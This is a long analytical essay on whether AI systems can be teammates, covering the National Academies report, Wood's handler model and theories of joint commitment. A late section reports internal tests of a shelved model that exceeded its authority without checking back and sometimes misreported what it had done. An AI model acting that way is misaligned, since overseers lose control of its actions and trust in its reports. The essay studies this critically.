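Their prototype for Army intelligence analysts, ALFRED, searches hundreds of thousands of documents in the background. It picks out what an analyst is likely to need now or later, and uses everything the analyst does in the program as feedback. Another prototype, CHEWBACCA, displays step-by-step instructions in augmented-reality glasses so that junior Navy mechanics can repair aircraft as experts would. A third, MAVERICK, looks for patterns in the output of missile-defence simulations.

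The principles seem sensible, but it is hard to tell what the sidekick image adds to them, since a spreadsheet designer could adopt nearly all of them. Bruni and colleagues say the image led to ideas that earlier approaches could not have produced, but they leave the comparison with other frameworks to future work and do not measure the effects of the prototypes they describe. They have applied the idea only to high-pressure settings and to pairs of one person and one machine. Two of the three authors also have a commercial interest in the idea, because they work for Aptima, which owns the trademark "Sidekick".

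The sidekick image may also raise the expectations that worried Shneiderman. Robin and Alfred are loyal people with good judgement, so "sidekick" could suggest more human qualities than "teammate" does. The image also does not fit every prototype. In the CHEWBACCA project, the machine supplies the expertise and the junior mechanic follows its instructions, so it is unclear which of them is the sidekick.

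### Another species

In Nancy Cooke's view, a machine can be a teammate without being human-like or in charge. In the discussion on McCarthy's forum, she quoted an article she had written with colleagues, which suggests that "we may do better to consider machine teammates as members of another species".

This answers much of Shneiderman's argument, since designers who think of a machine as another species have no reason to copy human abilities. They could give it superhuman sensors and still ask how it should coordinate with people. The answer works best for researchers, who can agree on what they mean by "teammate", and less well for an employee who reads "your new AI teammate" on a product page and hasn't agreed to any definition.

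People also learn more from the comparison about what not to expect than about what to expect. They know roughly what a dog can do because humans have lived with dogs for thousands of years, but they would have no such experience with a new species. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University, replying in the same discussion, thought that neither label helps much and that people need an accurate idea of what an agent can do "for them and to them". As an analogy, he said that a non-musician sees a guitar, while his son, a musician, sees a particular Gibson model built for playing the blues.

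Researchers working on a framework called COHUMAIN take a position close to Cooke's but more cautious. They warn against treating AI like any other teammate and see it as a partner that works under human direction, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Explore How AI Can Strengthen, Not Replace, Human Collaboration*.

### Humans as handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood develops the comparison with animals in the most detail, and he proposes a new title for the human rather than the machine. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems in areas such as medicine and war should regard themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. Opaque systems are those whose inner workings their users can't follow.

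Wood mainly argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on seeing how something works. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, but a handler learns when the dog is likely to misbehave. Training matters as much as natural ability. When told to "fetch", a hunting retriever bolts after the object, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe.

For AI, this means handlers should be involved from the training stage onwards. They should learn what data the system trains on, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they decide whether to deploy it and answer for the result. Afterwards, they help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. This proposal is much more specific than the sidekick and other-species comparisons because it sets out whom an organisation should train and when.

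Wood concedes several differences between dogs and AI systems:

- **Spread of failures:** One dog's mistake stays with that dog, but a fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once.
- **Causes of error:** Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy. AI systems make them because of programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or enemy interference, so handlers have to watch for different signs.
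- **Meaning of an error:** A dog's mistake usually has to do with one situation, whereas an AI system's mistake may reveal a wider fault.
- **Replaceability:** Armies want machines that they can afford to lose. Wood repeats a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, which is the kind of attachment he wants training to discourage.
- **Moral trust:** Handlers trust dogs partly as sincere companions, and it is unclear how an AI system could be sincere.

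The difference in causes of error is probably the most damaging. Handlers can read a frightened dog partly because fear shows in its body. A system with poisoned data may show no sign until it fails, and what a handler learns from ordinary mistakes may not help her recognise this kind of failure. Wood concedes in a note that owners who know their pets well are not always better at predicting what the animals will do. Familiarity might therefore make a handler trust a system more without making her better at judging when to trust it, unless she also has the technical knowledge that Wood recommends.

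Wood concludes that handlers should view AI systems as teammates whether or not the systems are really agents, because treating something opaque and unpredictable like a hammer is risky and perhaps negligent. But people can be careful with something opaque and unpredictable without regarding it as a teammate, as bomb-disposal technicians are with old shells. The danger justifies Wood's training programme, which would work just as well if handlers thought of the system as hazardous equipment.

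The programme also assumes that the organisation can help train the system, as an army might. Most companies that use language-model agents buy them already trained, and the supplier can change the model later. The companies' staff can get to know an agent by working with it, but they have little chance to watch it learn or to decide how to correct it.

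## The National Academies' case for treating AI as a teammate

Nancy Cooke and ten co-authors wrote *Human-AI Teaming*, a National Academies report that defends the idea of machine teammates at greater length than her forum reply did. The US Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, had asked for advice on what to study if people and AI systems were to make decisions together in military command. The committee started work in May 2021, held a two-day online workshop that July and had nine months to finish. The prepublication copy is dated 2021 and the final version 2022.

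The committee's task was to identify design considerations, gaps in knowledge and promising research, with a focus on people's effectiveness rather than on software. Research opportunities in human-robot interaction and in teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft were outside its scope. The task description already used the phrase "human-AI teaming", so nobody had asked the committee whether "team" was the right word, but it considered that question anyway.

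The report is a consensus study, so it gives the agreed view of the whole committee and represents the National Academies' position on the task. Outside experts reviewed a draft but were not asked to endorse its conclusions. The Air Force laboratory paid for the work but is not bound by it. This process gives the report more authority than one researcher's essay, but the members' agreement can't make up for missing evidence. Several members also already had a view on the question. According to her official biography, Cooke's research interests include human-AI-robot teaming, and the Defense Department funds most of her work. Christopher Miller, who sided with her in the forum discussion, was also a member. A committee of experts on teaming will naturally include people who believe in it, but that made this committee unlikely to reject the idea.

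### Findings and judgments

The committee often signals how firmly it holds a claim. It "finds" some things, and offers others as its opinion or judgment.

| Claim | How the committee presents it |
|---|---|
| There is significant value in considering people and AI as a team | A finding in the summary, but a feeling in the chapter that argues for it |
| "Teammate" does not imply that the machine is human, humanlike or on a par with people | Opinion |
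| Having a machine teammate does not mean losing human control | Plain assertion |
| People should generally have authority over the AI system | Belief |
| Three decades of research on teamwork give extensive guidance | Plain assertion, with one citation |
| A human-AI team will outperform its members only under certain conditions | Judgment |
| It is unclear whether models of human or animal teams suit human-AI teams | Finding |

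The change in the first row matters most. The National Academies committee "finds" in its summary that the team idea has significant value, but in the chapter itself it "strongly feels" that the idea has important benefits. The chapter supports this with definitions of teams and studies of how human teams perform. It cites no study comparing the results of designers who used the team idea with those of designers who did not. The central claim is therefore better read as the informed judgment of specialists than as a research finding.

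### The argument in steps

The committee makes its case in a section called "Should humans team with AI?" and fills in some of the steps in the next chapter. It starts from its functional definition of team membership and adds that an AI system needs some autonomy in carrying out its part. A person and such a system can meet the definition of a team because they can do together what neither could do alone. Designers should use the good deal that researchers already know about what makes teams succeed. None of this makes the machine equal or similar to a person, or free from human control.

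The step about function is sound within its limits, and the armed forces have long worked with birds and mammals. But as with the search dogs, it establishes team membership only by function, not by standing.

The case for the autonomy requirement is weaker. The committee never specifies how much autonomy is enough, and "What makes a good team leader?", the paper it cites for the requirement, is about human leaders.

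The committee also wavers over whether it means "teammate" literally. It defends the team "metaphor", yet says that a person and an AI system can meet the definition of a team, which would make them literally a team. In the first paragraph of its summary, it calls AI a tool and then says that the system must work well as a teammate. A reader can accept the metaphor as a useful way to think about design without accepting that any machine is a member of a team.

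The claims about equality and humanlike form follow from the functional definition. One member of a crew may fly the plane while another navigates, and the pilot may have the final say, so members can differ in skill and rank. The committee wants an AI system to do what AI does best, or what people would rather not do, and it thinks humanlike features mislead users.

Control is a harder issue. A team can have a captain, so people can keep their authority when a machine is called a teammate, but the label doesn't guarantee that they will. A NATO working group, which the committee cites, concluded that people have meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can influence the system, have time to do so, understand the situation and can predict how the system will behave. For example, an officer who may veto an air-defence system's decisions but has four seconds for each one would have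 very little control, even though she is formally in charge.

The committee also proposes research on AI as a manager that assembles teams, swaps members in and out, and resolves conflicting goals. This could be compatible with human authority, as when a dispatcher assigns ambulances under rules that a hospital has set. But people who take assignments from a machine all day have less control over their work than people who give it assignments, even if a human commander is in charge overall.

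### The reply to Shneiderman

The committee was responding to a note against the team metaphor that Shneiderman posted to an online discussion group in September 2021. It grants that his arguments have merit and that current systems fall well short of its criteria, but it still wants designers to try to meet them. The rest of its reply repeats that team members don't have to be human or equal.

The concession weakens the case for treating AI as a teammate less than it seems to, because the criteria describe an effective teammate. Someone can be a teammate without meeting them all, as a new recruit who communicates badly is.

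The rest of the reply largely misses Shneiderman's worry, which is about what users will infer from the word "teammate", not how specialists define it. The committee even accepts part of the psychology behind this worry. It says people attribute human qualities to all kinds of machines, including robot vacuum cleaners, and that humanlike features should not encourage this. It doesn't explain why a humanlike face would encourage it but a word normally used for humans would not.

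The committee recommends the teammate metaphor for research and design, so the disagreement is smaller if the recommendation is read literally. An engineering group could design a system as if it were a teammate and give the finished product a plainer name.

The committee also proposes a measure that could help settle the matter, the "over-promise rate", which is the share of relevant situations in which an AI system falls short of what people expected of it. If an agent disappoints its users in 30 of 200 tasks, its rate is 15 per cent. If the company then starts calling it a teammate and users expect more, the same performance might disappoint them in 50 tasks, raising the rate to 25 per cent. The committee notes that lowering expectations reduces the rate just as improving performance does, and contrasts this with marketing that sets expectations high to win sales or research money. This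 criticism of marketing is close to Shneiderman's own complaint. An experiment that varied only the label could test whether calling a system a teammate raises the rate.

### Four conditions for a better team

People often assume that a human-AI team will do better than either the people or the AI alone. The committee disagrees unless the people can do four things:

- understand and predict what the AI system does
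- trust it to an appropriate degree
- make accurate decisions using what it tells them
- control it in time and in a suitable way.

A team could meet all of these necessary conditions and still do worse than its best member, for instance because talking to the machine takes too long. The conditions are the committee's judgment, and only experiments can show how often mixed teams reach the standard.

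All four conditions apply to working with any powerful machine, not only with a teammate. A crane operator also has to predict how the crane will move, trust it no more than its reliability warrants, read its load gauge correctly and stop it in time. Shneiderman could accept the same conditions for his supertools. The conditions therefore support careful design more than they support treating AI as a teammate.

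The conditions are also hard to satisfy, according to the committee's own evidence. Decades of research on automation show that people who supervise a reliable system get bored or turn to other work, and are then slow to notice when it goes wrong. They often misunderstand how the system works, and if it gives a wrong recommendation, they become more likely to make the same mistake. An analyst who would have identified a ship correctly by herself may accept the system's wrong label, so the third condition can fail just when the team most needs her judgment. The committee concludes that people cannot count as independent judges of an AI system's recommendations. It hopes that better displays, explanations and training will help, but it mostly lists these as topics for further study.

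### Three decades of guidance, and a gap

The committee says that designing an AI system to work well as a teammate makes it more human-centred, because more than three decades of research on teamwork provide extensive guidance. A few pages later it finds that nobody knows whether the models of human and animal teams, or the methods for improving such teams, are appropriate for human-AI teams. If they are not, the research does not provide the guidance the committee's argument relies on.

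The two statements can both stand if research on human teams supplies questions rather than answers. Studies of military crews found that the most successful ones communicated clearly, offered help and took on extra tasks when needed. Designers can look for the same behaviors in a mixed crew of people and machines. In the drone-crew study that the committee cites, researchers who had studied human teams knew to check whether a program anticipated what its human partners needed to know. It could talk to them but did not anticipate their needs. That doesn't show that a machine which volunteers more information will improve a mixed crew, since it might equally overwhelm people with messages. So the finding does weaken the claim of extensive guidance, but it leaves the more modest claim that research on human teams can suggest what to check.

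According to the committee, researchers have mostly studied human teams that last only hours, meet in one place and have a rigid structure. The Air Force wanted to know about teams that last much longer, are spread over large distances and change over time. Very little is known about how to put such teams together, even when every member is human.

Two of the benefits the committee expects are also in tension. It thinks team members should back each other up, which requires some overlap in what they can do, but also that AI systems should specialise in narrow tasks and not replicate human abilities. If only the machine can combine data from 40 sensors fast enough to be useful, nobody can take over when it fails. Where people once could do the task, their skills may fade from lack of practice. A design can balance overlap and specialisation, but designers can't work out the right balance from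 the advice to treat the machine as a teammate.

### Does the argument need the word?

Most of the committee's argument concerns interdependence. The committee argues that people and machines increasingly depend on each other's actions, that the need to coordinate grows as machines become more capable, and that designers who test the machine alone will miss problems that arise between it and its users. These claims could be true, and could guide design, even if nobody called machines "teammates".

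The committee comes close to showing this. It describes the Surfside rescue as the joint activity of different actors who have to coordinate, which is roughly how Michael Rayo preferred to think about machines in the forum discussion. It also praises "coactive design", a method by Matthew Johnson and colleagues that puts interdependencies first. Engineers who use it to work out who must warn whom when a plan changes will get the same answer whether they call the machine a teammate, a component or a supertool.

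The word "teammate" might remind designers to ask such questions. The committee concludes that the need for a framework becomes apparent once people consider AI as part of a team rather than "simply a tool capable of limited actions". This is plausible, especially for software engineers who have never thought about coordination, but it is a claim about how designers think, and the committee presents no test of it. The word also makes a large body of research easier to find, which helps only as far as the research applies.

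### Quandt's review and the Navy's shortlist

Ryan Quandt of Claremont Graduate University raised the philosophical objection in *‘Human-AI Teaming’ – Review of the National Academies of Science Report* (2023). Quandt agrees with the committee that a team's performance is more than the sum of its members' performances. But he argues that the committee offers no theory of what a team requires beyond ordinary interaction between people and AI, and no model of how the two fit together. He also says the committee treats interdependence as essential without defining it.

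Quandt's best example is a person who sits at a station and does as she is told, unaware that she is working with others towards a goal. She has a role and contributes to the result, so a purely functional account would seem to count her as a team member, but Quandt thinks she isn't one. He concludes that such accounts may leave out shared intent, coordination and relative autonomy. The committee could reply that it expects effective teammates to understand the team's overall goal. But that would add a mental requirement to the functional ones, and the committee would then have to explain what it means for a machine to understand a goal.

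Quandt's requirement is too strong, however. He wants an AI teammate to be aware of its task, aware that its partner is aware of hers, aware that she is aware of its awareness, and so on without end. Search dogs would fail this test, and two tired nurses on a night shift might fail it too. His proposed remedy, a mathematical and physical model of teaming, also follows the approach of William Lawless, who invited him to write the review and annotated a draft. This connection suggests caution about the remedy but doesn't weaken the objection that interdependence is undefined.

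The committee's 57 research objectives posed a more practical difficulty for the Navy. They range from better measures of teamwork to a new language for people and machines. The committee sorted them into near-, mid- and far-term goals but said it could not fully prioritize them because they all mattered. In *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy*, Wong, Chiou and colleagues (2024) reply that it is impossible to tackle every priority. They describe a workshop at a Navy laboratory in San Diego where about two dozen researchers and sailors settled on five.

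In the near term, the group wanted measures of how effective a human-AI team is, and testbeds for trying out such teams. Its next priority was research on how people and AI should share tasks. Its longer-term priorities were AI systems that are aware of their human teammates, and development groups that combine several disciplines.

The workshop accepted the team idea and cut the list because it was too long. This friendly reception was not wholly independent, because Erin Chiou, a co-author of the Navy paper, had also sat on the National Academies committee. The order of the priorities is still revealing, because if researchers need to work out how to measure an effective human-AI team, they can't yet know how much the team idea improves one. In 2025, *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, by Wong, Bennett and colleagues, still described objective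 measures of teaming as something their work would produce. Jason Wong, who worked on both projects, also wanted to know what leads sailors to see a system as a teammate instead of a tool. He gave the example of software that recommends a plan and adjusts it when a ship needs repairs, but didn't say which of the two sailors would call it.

### Which assumptions have dated

The committee's list of AI's limits describes the systems of 2021, and its members expected it to change. Several items no longer hold. The committee wrote that many systems struggled with natural language, but Team Agent and Claude Tag can follow a group chat between people, pick out a problem and reply in ordinary English. The 2025 review of experiments *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* used large language models as its leading example of AI, although it still organised much of its discussion around roles, shared mental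 models and backup, as older research on human teams does.

The committee took seriously the research goal of creating a special human-AI language to replace natural language. Improvements in AI's use of language remove one reason for that goal, but the other reason remains, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Pilots who all speak fluent English still use short codes in the air. A fluent agent can also coordinate badly, for example by sending an excellent message to the wrong person or an hour late.

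The committee also wrote that AI based on machine learning has no model of causation, and so cannot predict future events or simulate what its actions would do. This is out of date as a description of what systems can do. A coding agent can trace a slow web page to its cause and prepare a fix, as in the checkout example. It may or may not have a causal model in some deeper sense, but its colleagues mostly need to know whether the fix works. The prediction that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future also looks too confident now. It might still prove right about combat, because success at programming is weak evidence about situations where an enemy tries to deceive the system and nobody can rerun a failed attempt.

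The most consequential change is that language-model agents are generalists. The committee expected an AI teammate to stick to narrow tasks, as a dog does, which was partly why it preferred the comparison with animals. One agent may now file bug reports, arrange meetings and draft code in a single morning, all of which its human colleagues can also do. This overlap makes it easier for people and machines to back each other up, as the committee hoped, but it also makes their differences harder to see. People don't expect a search dog to keep a secret or admit that it has forgotten something, but they may well expect both from an agent that writes like a colleague. In 2021 the committee could reasonably say that "teammate" does not mean "humanlike", and the definition hasn't changed since, but the machines have become more likely to give the opposite impression.

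## Whether a machine can share a commitment

A machine can fill a role on a team, as the National Academies say, and still lack something that people expect of a colleague, which is commitment. One argument against machine teammates starts from this:

1. Teammates are committed to a shared goal and to one another.
2. To be committed, someone must have something at stake or understand what an obligation is.
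3. Machines have nothing at stake and do not understand obligations.
4. So machines are not teammates.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the premises are true depends on what it takes to act together, which philosophers dispute, and on what "commitment" means.

Suppose Ines and Paul are carrying a piano down a narrow staircase. Ines has the upper end, and Paul has the lower end, walking backwards and unable to see the steps. Neither could hold the piano alone.

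### Plans that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that people can act together using much the same abilities that let each of them plan alone. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives five conditions. Applied to the piano, they are:

- Ines and Paul each intend that the two of them get the piano down.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, so neither plans to trick or force the other into it.
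- Each intends that their detailed plans will mesh and that they will respond to each other on the way. Their plans would not mesh if she meant to turn the piano on the landing and he meant to go straight on.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
- All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

Readiness to help follows from these conditions. Ines's intention includes Paul's part, so if his grip slips, she has to help him or fail at something she intends. According to Hoffman's (2003) summary in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, Bratman's earlier work treated commitment to mutual support as a separate feature, alongside mutual responsiveness and commitment to the joint activity.

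Bratman thinks Ines is irrational if she knowingly ignores Paul's slipping grip. She may also be breaking an obligation to him, but that depends on further facts, such as whether she promised. He thinks the members of a string quartet could play together superbly while all denying that they owed each other anything.

Bratman presents his conditions as enough for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary. A robot that failed one of them might still act together with Ines in some other way, so his account does not support the premise that all teammates must be committed to one another.

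### Standing to complain

Margaret Gilbert's account supports that premise much better. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) asks what two people out on a walk together have that two people merely walking side by side lack. Her answer is that each has a claim on the other, so if one draws ahead, the other is entitled to rebuke him. A common aim doesn't give them this claim, because two people may both want to keep walking alongside each other, and both know it, without either owing the other anything.

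If Ines and Paul were carrying a piano downstairs only because each wanted it there, she might be dismayed when he put his end down and left. If they had agreed to carry it together, she could also demand that he come back. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert treats her standing to demand this, her standing to rebuke him and his obligation to her as the same relation described in three ways.

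Gilbert doubts that this obligation is moral, since people with no concept of moral duty could presumably still go for a walk together. It isn't just self-interest either, because acting against one's own interests doesn't give anyone else the right to complain. She traces it to a joint commitment. Each person expresses readiness to pursue the goal with the other, and when both have done so, they become bound at the same moment and neither can release himself alone. The exchange can be as short as "Want to X?" and "Sure", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

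Suppose Ines and Paul agree to carry the piano, but each secretly means to walk off halfway. Gilbert would say that they still have a collective goal, because they agreed to it. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman replies that people in such a case lack the kind of shared intention that explains how people coordinate.

Surveys of ordinary people have not settled whether joint action requires commitment. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* reports hints of a link between the two but no evidence that commitment is required, while six other survey studies favoured Gilbert's view that it is. The answers show how people use the phrase "acting together", which is weak evidence about what a machine would need to act together with someone.

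### A robot at the lower end

A robot with cameras, force sensors and software for planning its movements could take Paul's place. It could change its plan when Ines changes hers, take more of the weight when she tires and stop when she stops. This would meet much of Bratman's account, provided that the robot's stored plans count as intentions. They could, because Bratman identifies intentions largely by what they do in planning. An agent with an intention works out how to carry it out, rules out conflicting options and doesn't reconsider it without reason, and software can do all three.

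Gilbert's account is harder for the robot to satisfy. If it sets down its end and rolls away to recharge, Ines can shout at it, but it is doubtful that this is a rebuke, any more than shouting at a jammed printer is. A rebuke normally assumes that the other party can recognise that it owed something. Each party should also have standing to make demands of the other. When Team Agent asked the engineering lead for private feedback, it used the words of a colleague with a claim on the lead, but it could produce those words without having such a claim.

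Gilbert's account requires a will to bind, and people who understand that they are bound. It doesn't require the robot to have anything at stake, since someone who agrees insincerely and doesn't care about the result is still bound.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass reached their doubts about robots through research on human teams. In 2007 they argued that successful teammates need to do six things:

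- share a common goal
- share mental models
- put the group's needs before their own
- see their dependence on each other as a good thing
- know their roles and fulfil them
- trust each other.

Groom and Nass thought robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. They expected that robots might therefore prove untrustworthy and that people would reject them from teams. They suggested that designers look for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

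The carrying robot can fulfil a role. Whether it shares Ines's mental model depends on how well each can predict the other. Machines have probably improved at this since 2007. The prediction that people would reject robots now looks too general, because one team took warmly to Team Agent.

The requirement to put the group's needs first is closest to the argument from commitment. When Paul keeps hold of the piano although his back hurts, Ines learns that getting it down safely matters to him. The robot might hold on until its motors burned out, which would be at least as useful. But it wouldn't be making a sacrifice, and Ines wouldn't learn that the piano's safety mattered to it, because a robot without a self has no needs to put second.

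However, sacrifice seems to be evidence of commitment rather than part of it. If Paul loved moving pianos and had nothing else to do that day, he would give up nothing by staying and could still be committed to the job. Having something at stake makes a person's word easier to believe and gives the others a way to put pressure on him. If so, the argument against machine teammates has to rest on the claim that machines don't understand obligation.

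### Commitment as a goal that persists

In *On Acting Together* (1990), the computer scientists Levesque, Cohen and Nunes define commitment without mentioning stakes or obligation. They start from a weakness in the idea that acting together is just matching individual intentions. Suppose Ines and Paul are carrying a piano. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. Paul then sees that the piano will not fit round the turn. He drops his intention, since he can't carry it out, and nothing in the arrangement requires him to tell her. Even if Paul would never give up without telling her, Ines might mistake a pause for a sign that he has given up, and let go.

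*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts two drivers in a convoy with drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by obeying signs but aren't doing anything together. In the convoy, the driver behind might conclude from an unexpected turn that the leader is lost.

What holds a convoy together, on this theory, is a joint persistent goal. Its definition uses the idea of mutual belief, which means that both parties believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on. Ines and Paul have a joint persistent goal of getting the piano downstairs if:

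1. They mutually believe that it is not downstairs yet.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants it to get there.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has at least a "weak goal" of getting it there, until they mutually believe that it has arrived, that it never will, or that the reason for moving it no longer holds.

In symbols, with $p$ for the piano being downstairs and $q$ for the reason to move it:

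$$\mathrm{JPG}(p,q) = \mathrm{MB}(\neg p) \wedge \mathrm{MG}(p) \wedge \mathrm{UNTIL}\,\big[\mathrm{MB}(p) \vee \mathrm{MB}(\Box\neg p) \vee \mathrm{MB}(\neg q)\big]\ \mathrm{WMG}(p)$$

MB stands for mutual belief, MG for the mutual goal, and WMG for the mutual belief in each other's weak goals. $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true.

The weak goal is the most important part of this account. Paul has one if he still wants the piano downstairs, or if he has privately found out that it is already there or can't be moved there, and wants to make this mutually believed. Later versions add the case where he finds out that the job has become irrelevant, for instance because the buyer has cancelled. So when Paul sees that the turn is too tight, he stops trying to get the piano down, but he now has the goal of making sure that Ines knows, and he keeps it until she does. Gary Klein and colleagues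 later included a similar expectation in what they called the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep working together.

The definition also explains why people who work together say "ready" and "OK" so often, since these words maintain the mutual belief that the job is still under way. One awkward consequence is that if Ines suspects Paul doesn't share the goal, they have no joint commitment, even if he is sincere.

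To satisfy the definition, a machine needs beliefs, goals and persistence. Levesque and colleagues had machines in mind, since they note that their pronouns cover robots. If their definition is right, a machine can be committed without having anything at stake or any concept of obligation.

### Tambe's helicopter pilots

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe turned this logical definition into working software. He had been programming simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises in the mid-1990s. At first he gave them separate coordination plans for particular situations, but the pilots failed whenever something happened that no plan covered. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for word from a scout that had crashed into a hillside.

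Tambe replaced these plans with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork based mainly on joint intentions. The pilots work roughly like this:

1. The leader broadcasts a request to take up a team task, and repeats it if the others don't answer in time.
2. The others confirm in turn. The task begins only when all of them have confirmed.
3. A pilot that finds the task achieved, impossible or irrelevant tells the team before the task ends. If it sees tanks on the route, for example, it announces that the flight plan is off and gives the tanks' position, rather than evading them alone.
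4. If a pilot can no longer fill a role that the task depends on, the others look for a substitute whose present role is less critical. If there is none, they abandon the task together.

The pilots don't announce everything, because messages cost time and can give away their position. A pilot speaks only if $\tau \times C_{mt} > C_c$, where $\tau$ is the chance that the others don't already know, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the confusion that silence would cause and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Ines hasn't noticed a loose step, a fall would cost 500 and a warning costs 1. Silence then has an expected cost of 50, and a robot following this rule would warn her. (STEAM itself used only rough values such as "low" and "high".)

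Tambe compared three versions of a four-pilot team under six conditions, which differed in such things as visibility and the penalty for sending messages. The team that weighed this penalty completed its mission in all six. So did a team that always communicated, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A third team, which communicated only when the stakes were high, couldn't complete its basic mission. STEAM also dealt with all nine earlier failures that Tambe lists, although in two of them the pilots only went home instead of waiting forever. He reused every STEAM rule, without adding any, for a second set of helicopters that carried troops, but only 38 per cent of the rules for simulated football.

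This is good evidence that a program can do what the theory requires and that doing so helps, but it is weaker evidence about teams of people and machines. The pilots' teammates were other programs running the same rules, so mutual belief was fairly easy to reach. Ines would have to learn what the robot's signals meant, and she might not trust them.

### What the robot still lacks

With STEAM's rules, the robot on the stairs would confirm before it lifted, warn Ines about the turn and never abandon the job without telling her, which is most of what she needs from Paul. But the definition gives the robot only a goal of telling her, not a duty. If a software fault deleted that goal, the joint commitment would be gone, and nothing in the definition implies that the robot would have wronged her. By contrast, if Paul lost interest halfway down, Gilbert would say that he still owed Ines his help,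 because he can't release himself from the commitment.

Paul's agreement to carry the piano meant something partly because he could have refused. If a machine can't refuse, its agreement shows little more than that it is switched on. The theory that Tambe started from allows an agent to refuse a request, but in STEAM itself, a subordinate that disagrees adopts the leader's choice anyway, because Tambe left negotiation for later work.

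Levesque and colleagues admit that their account also offers no way to recognise true commitment or avoid being deceived. With STEAM, engineers can partly make up for this by reading the rules. With a language-model agent they usually can't, because nobody wrote a rule that makes it persist or report back. They have to judge it by its behaviour, as Ines judges Paul, but unlike her they don't know what would lead it to stop.

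So the argument from commitment doesn't rule out machines as teammates by function, any more than it rules out search dogs. It does count against machines as teammates by standing, and joint intentions theory doesn't rebut that objection. A company might take on the obligation for its robot, but Ines would then have a claim on the company, not on the robot.

### Acting together without obligations

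A two-year-old can help a parent push a piano stool across a room, and it seems wrong to deny that they are doing it together. Such cases are a problem for the view that all joint action requires a grasp of obligation, or even intentions as elaborate as those Bratman describes.

Some researchers have therefore looked for conditions that a small child could meet. In 2006, Natalie Sebanz and colleagues defined joint action very broadly, as any social interaction in which individuals coordinate in space and time to change something in their surroundings. Many other social animals do this, and ants carrying a crumb presumably do too.

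The philosopher Stephen Butterfill has a somewhat stricter account. Each party's actions must aim at the same outcome, and each party must expect the other to act towards it and expect it to result from both their efforts. The child doesn't need to think about the parent's intentions, only about what the parent is going to do. A piano-carrying robot could plausibly meet these conditions, if a prediction in its software counts as an expectation.

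A 2009 experiment by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues suggests that children can play with a partner before they understand that a joint commitment obliges the partner to continue. An adult played a game with a child and then stopped. Sometimes the two had first agreed to play together, and sometimes the adult had just joined in with what the child was doing. Three-year-olds tried to get the adult to resume, or waited for her, more often when there had been an agreement. The agreement made no difference to how two-year-olds responded, though they may have understood more than they showed in the game.

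This supports the case for the robot only up to a point. A child who pushes the stool is acting together with her parent, but nobody would put her on a removals crew, where people rely on each other to carry heavy loads on stairs. Adults also tell children off partly to teach them what they owe others, and expect them to learn it.

### A model that did not keep to its task

OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 for failings that the piano example can help analyse. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing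 tasks instead of stopping early. Neither article discusses the model as a teammate, and OpenAI itself described the failings in terms of scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

In terms of joint intentions theory, the model got better at persisting and worse at something close to reporting back. The comparison is approximate, because the theory requires an agent to report whether the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, but not to report every step it took.

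The theory does even less to address the model's other failing. A robot that sawed off the banister to get the piano round the turn would be faithfully pursuing the joint goal, and it could truthfully tell Ines that the piano was downstairs. Tambe's pilots would have been less likely to do this, because they had to agree on each team task, not only the final goal. Bratman's condition that plans must mesh rules it out if Ines planned to keep the staircase intact. A machine teammate therefore needs a persistent goal and some limit on how it pursues that goal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

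These tests don't show that machines are incapable of commitment. They concern one unreleased model, and people also exceed their instructions and hide it. When Paul does so, Ines still considers him a teammate, though a bad one, and she would expect an apology. OpenAI withheld the model, looked for the cause and kept refining it, as a company would with a defective product.

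## Whether people and machines can adapt to each other

A robot that never abandoned the piano could still be a bad partner for Ines. She might be unable to tell what it was about to do, or it might not detect that she was tiring. Cognitive engineers, who study how people think and act when they work with complex equipment, have tried to describe what this mutual adjustment requires. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists what a machine would have to do to fit in with the people around it. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a book chapter by four of the same five researchers, gives the underlying theory.

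### What joint activity requires

On their account, work is a joint activity if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and then combine them are only working in parallel.

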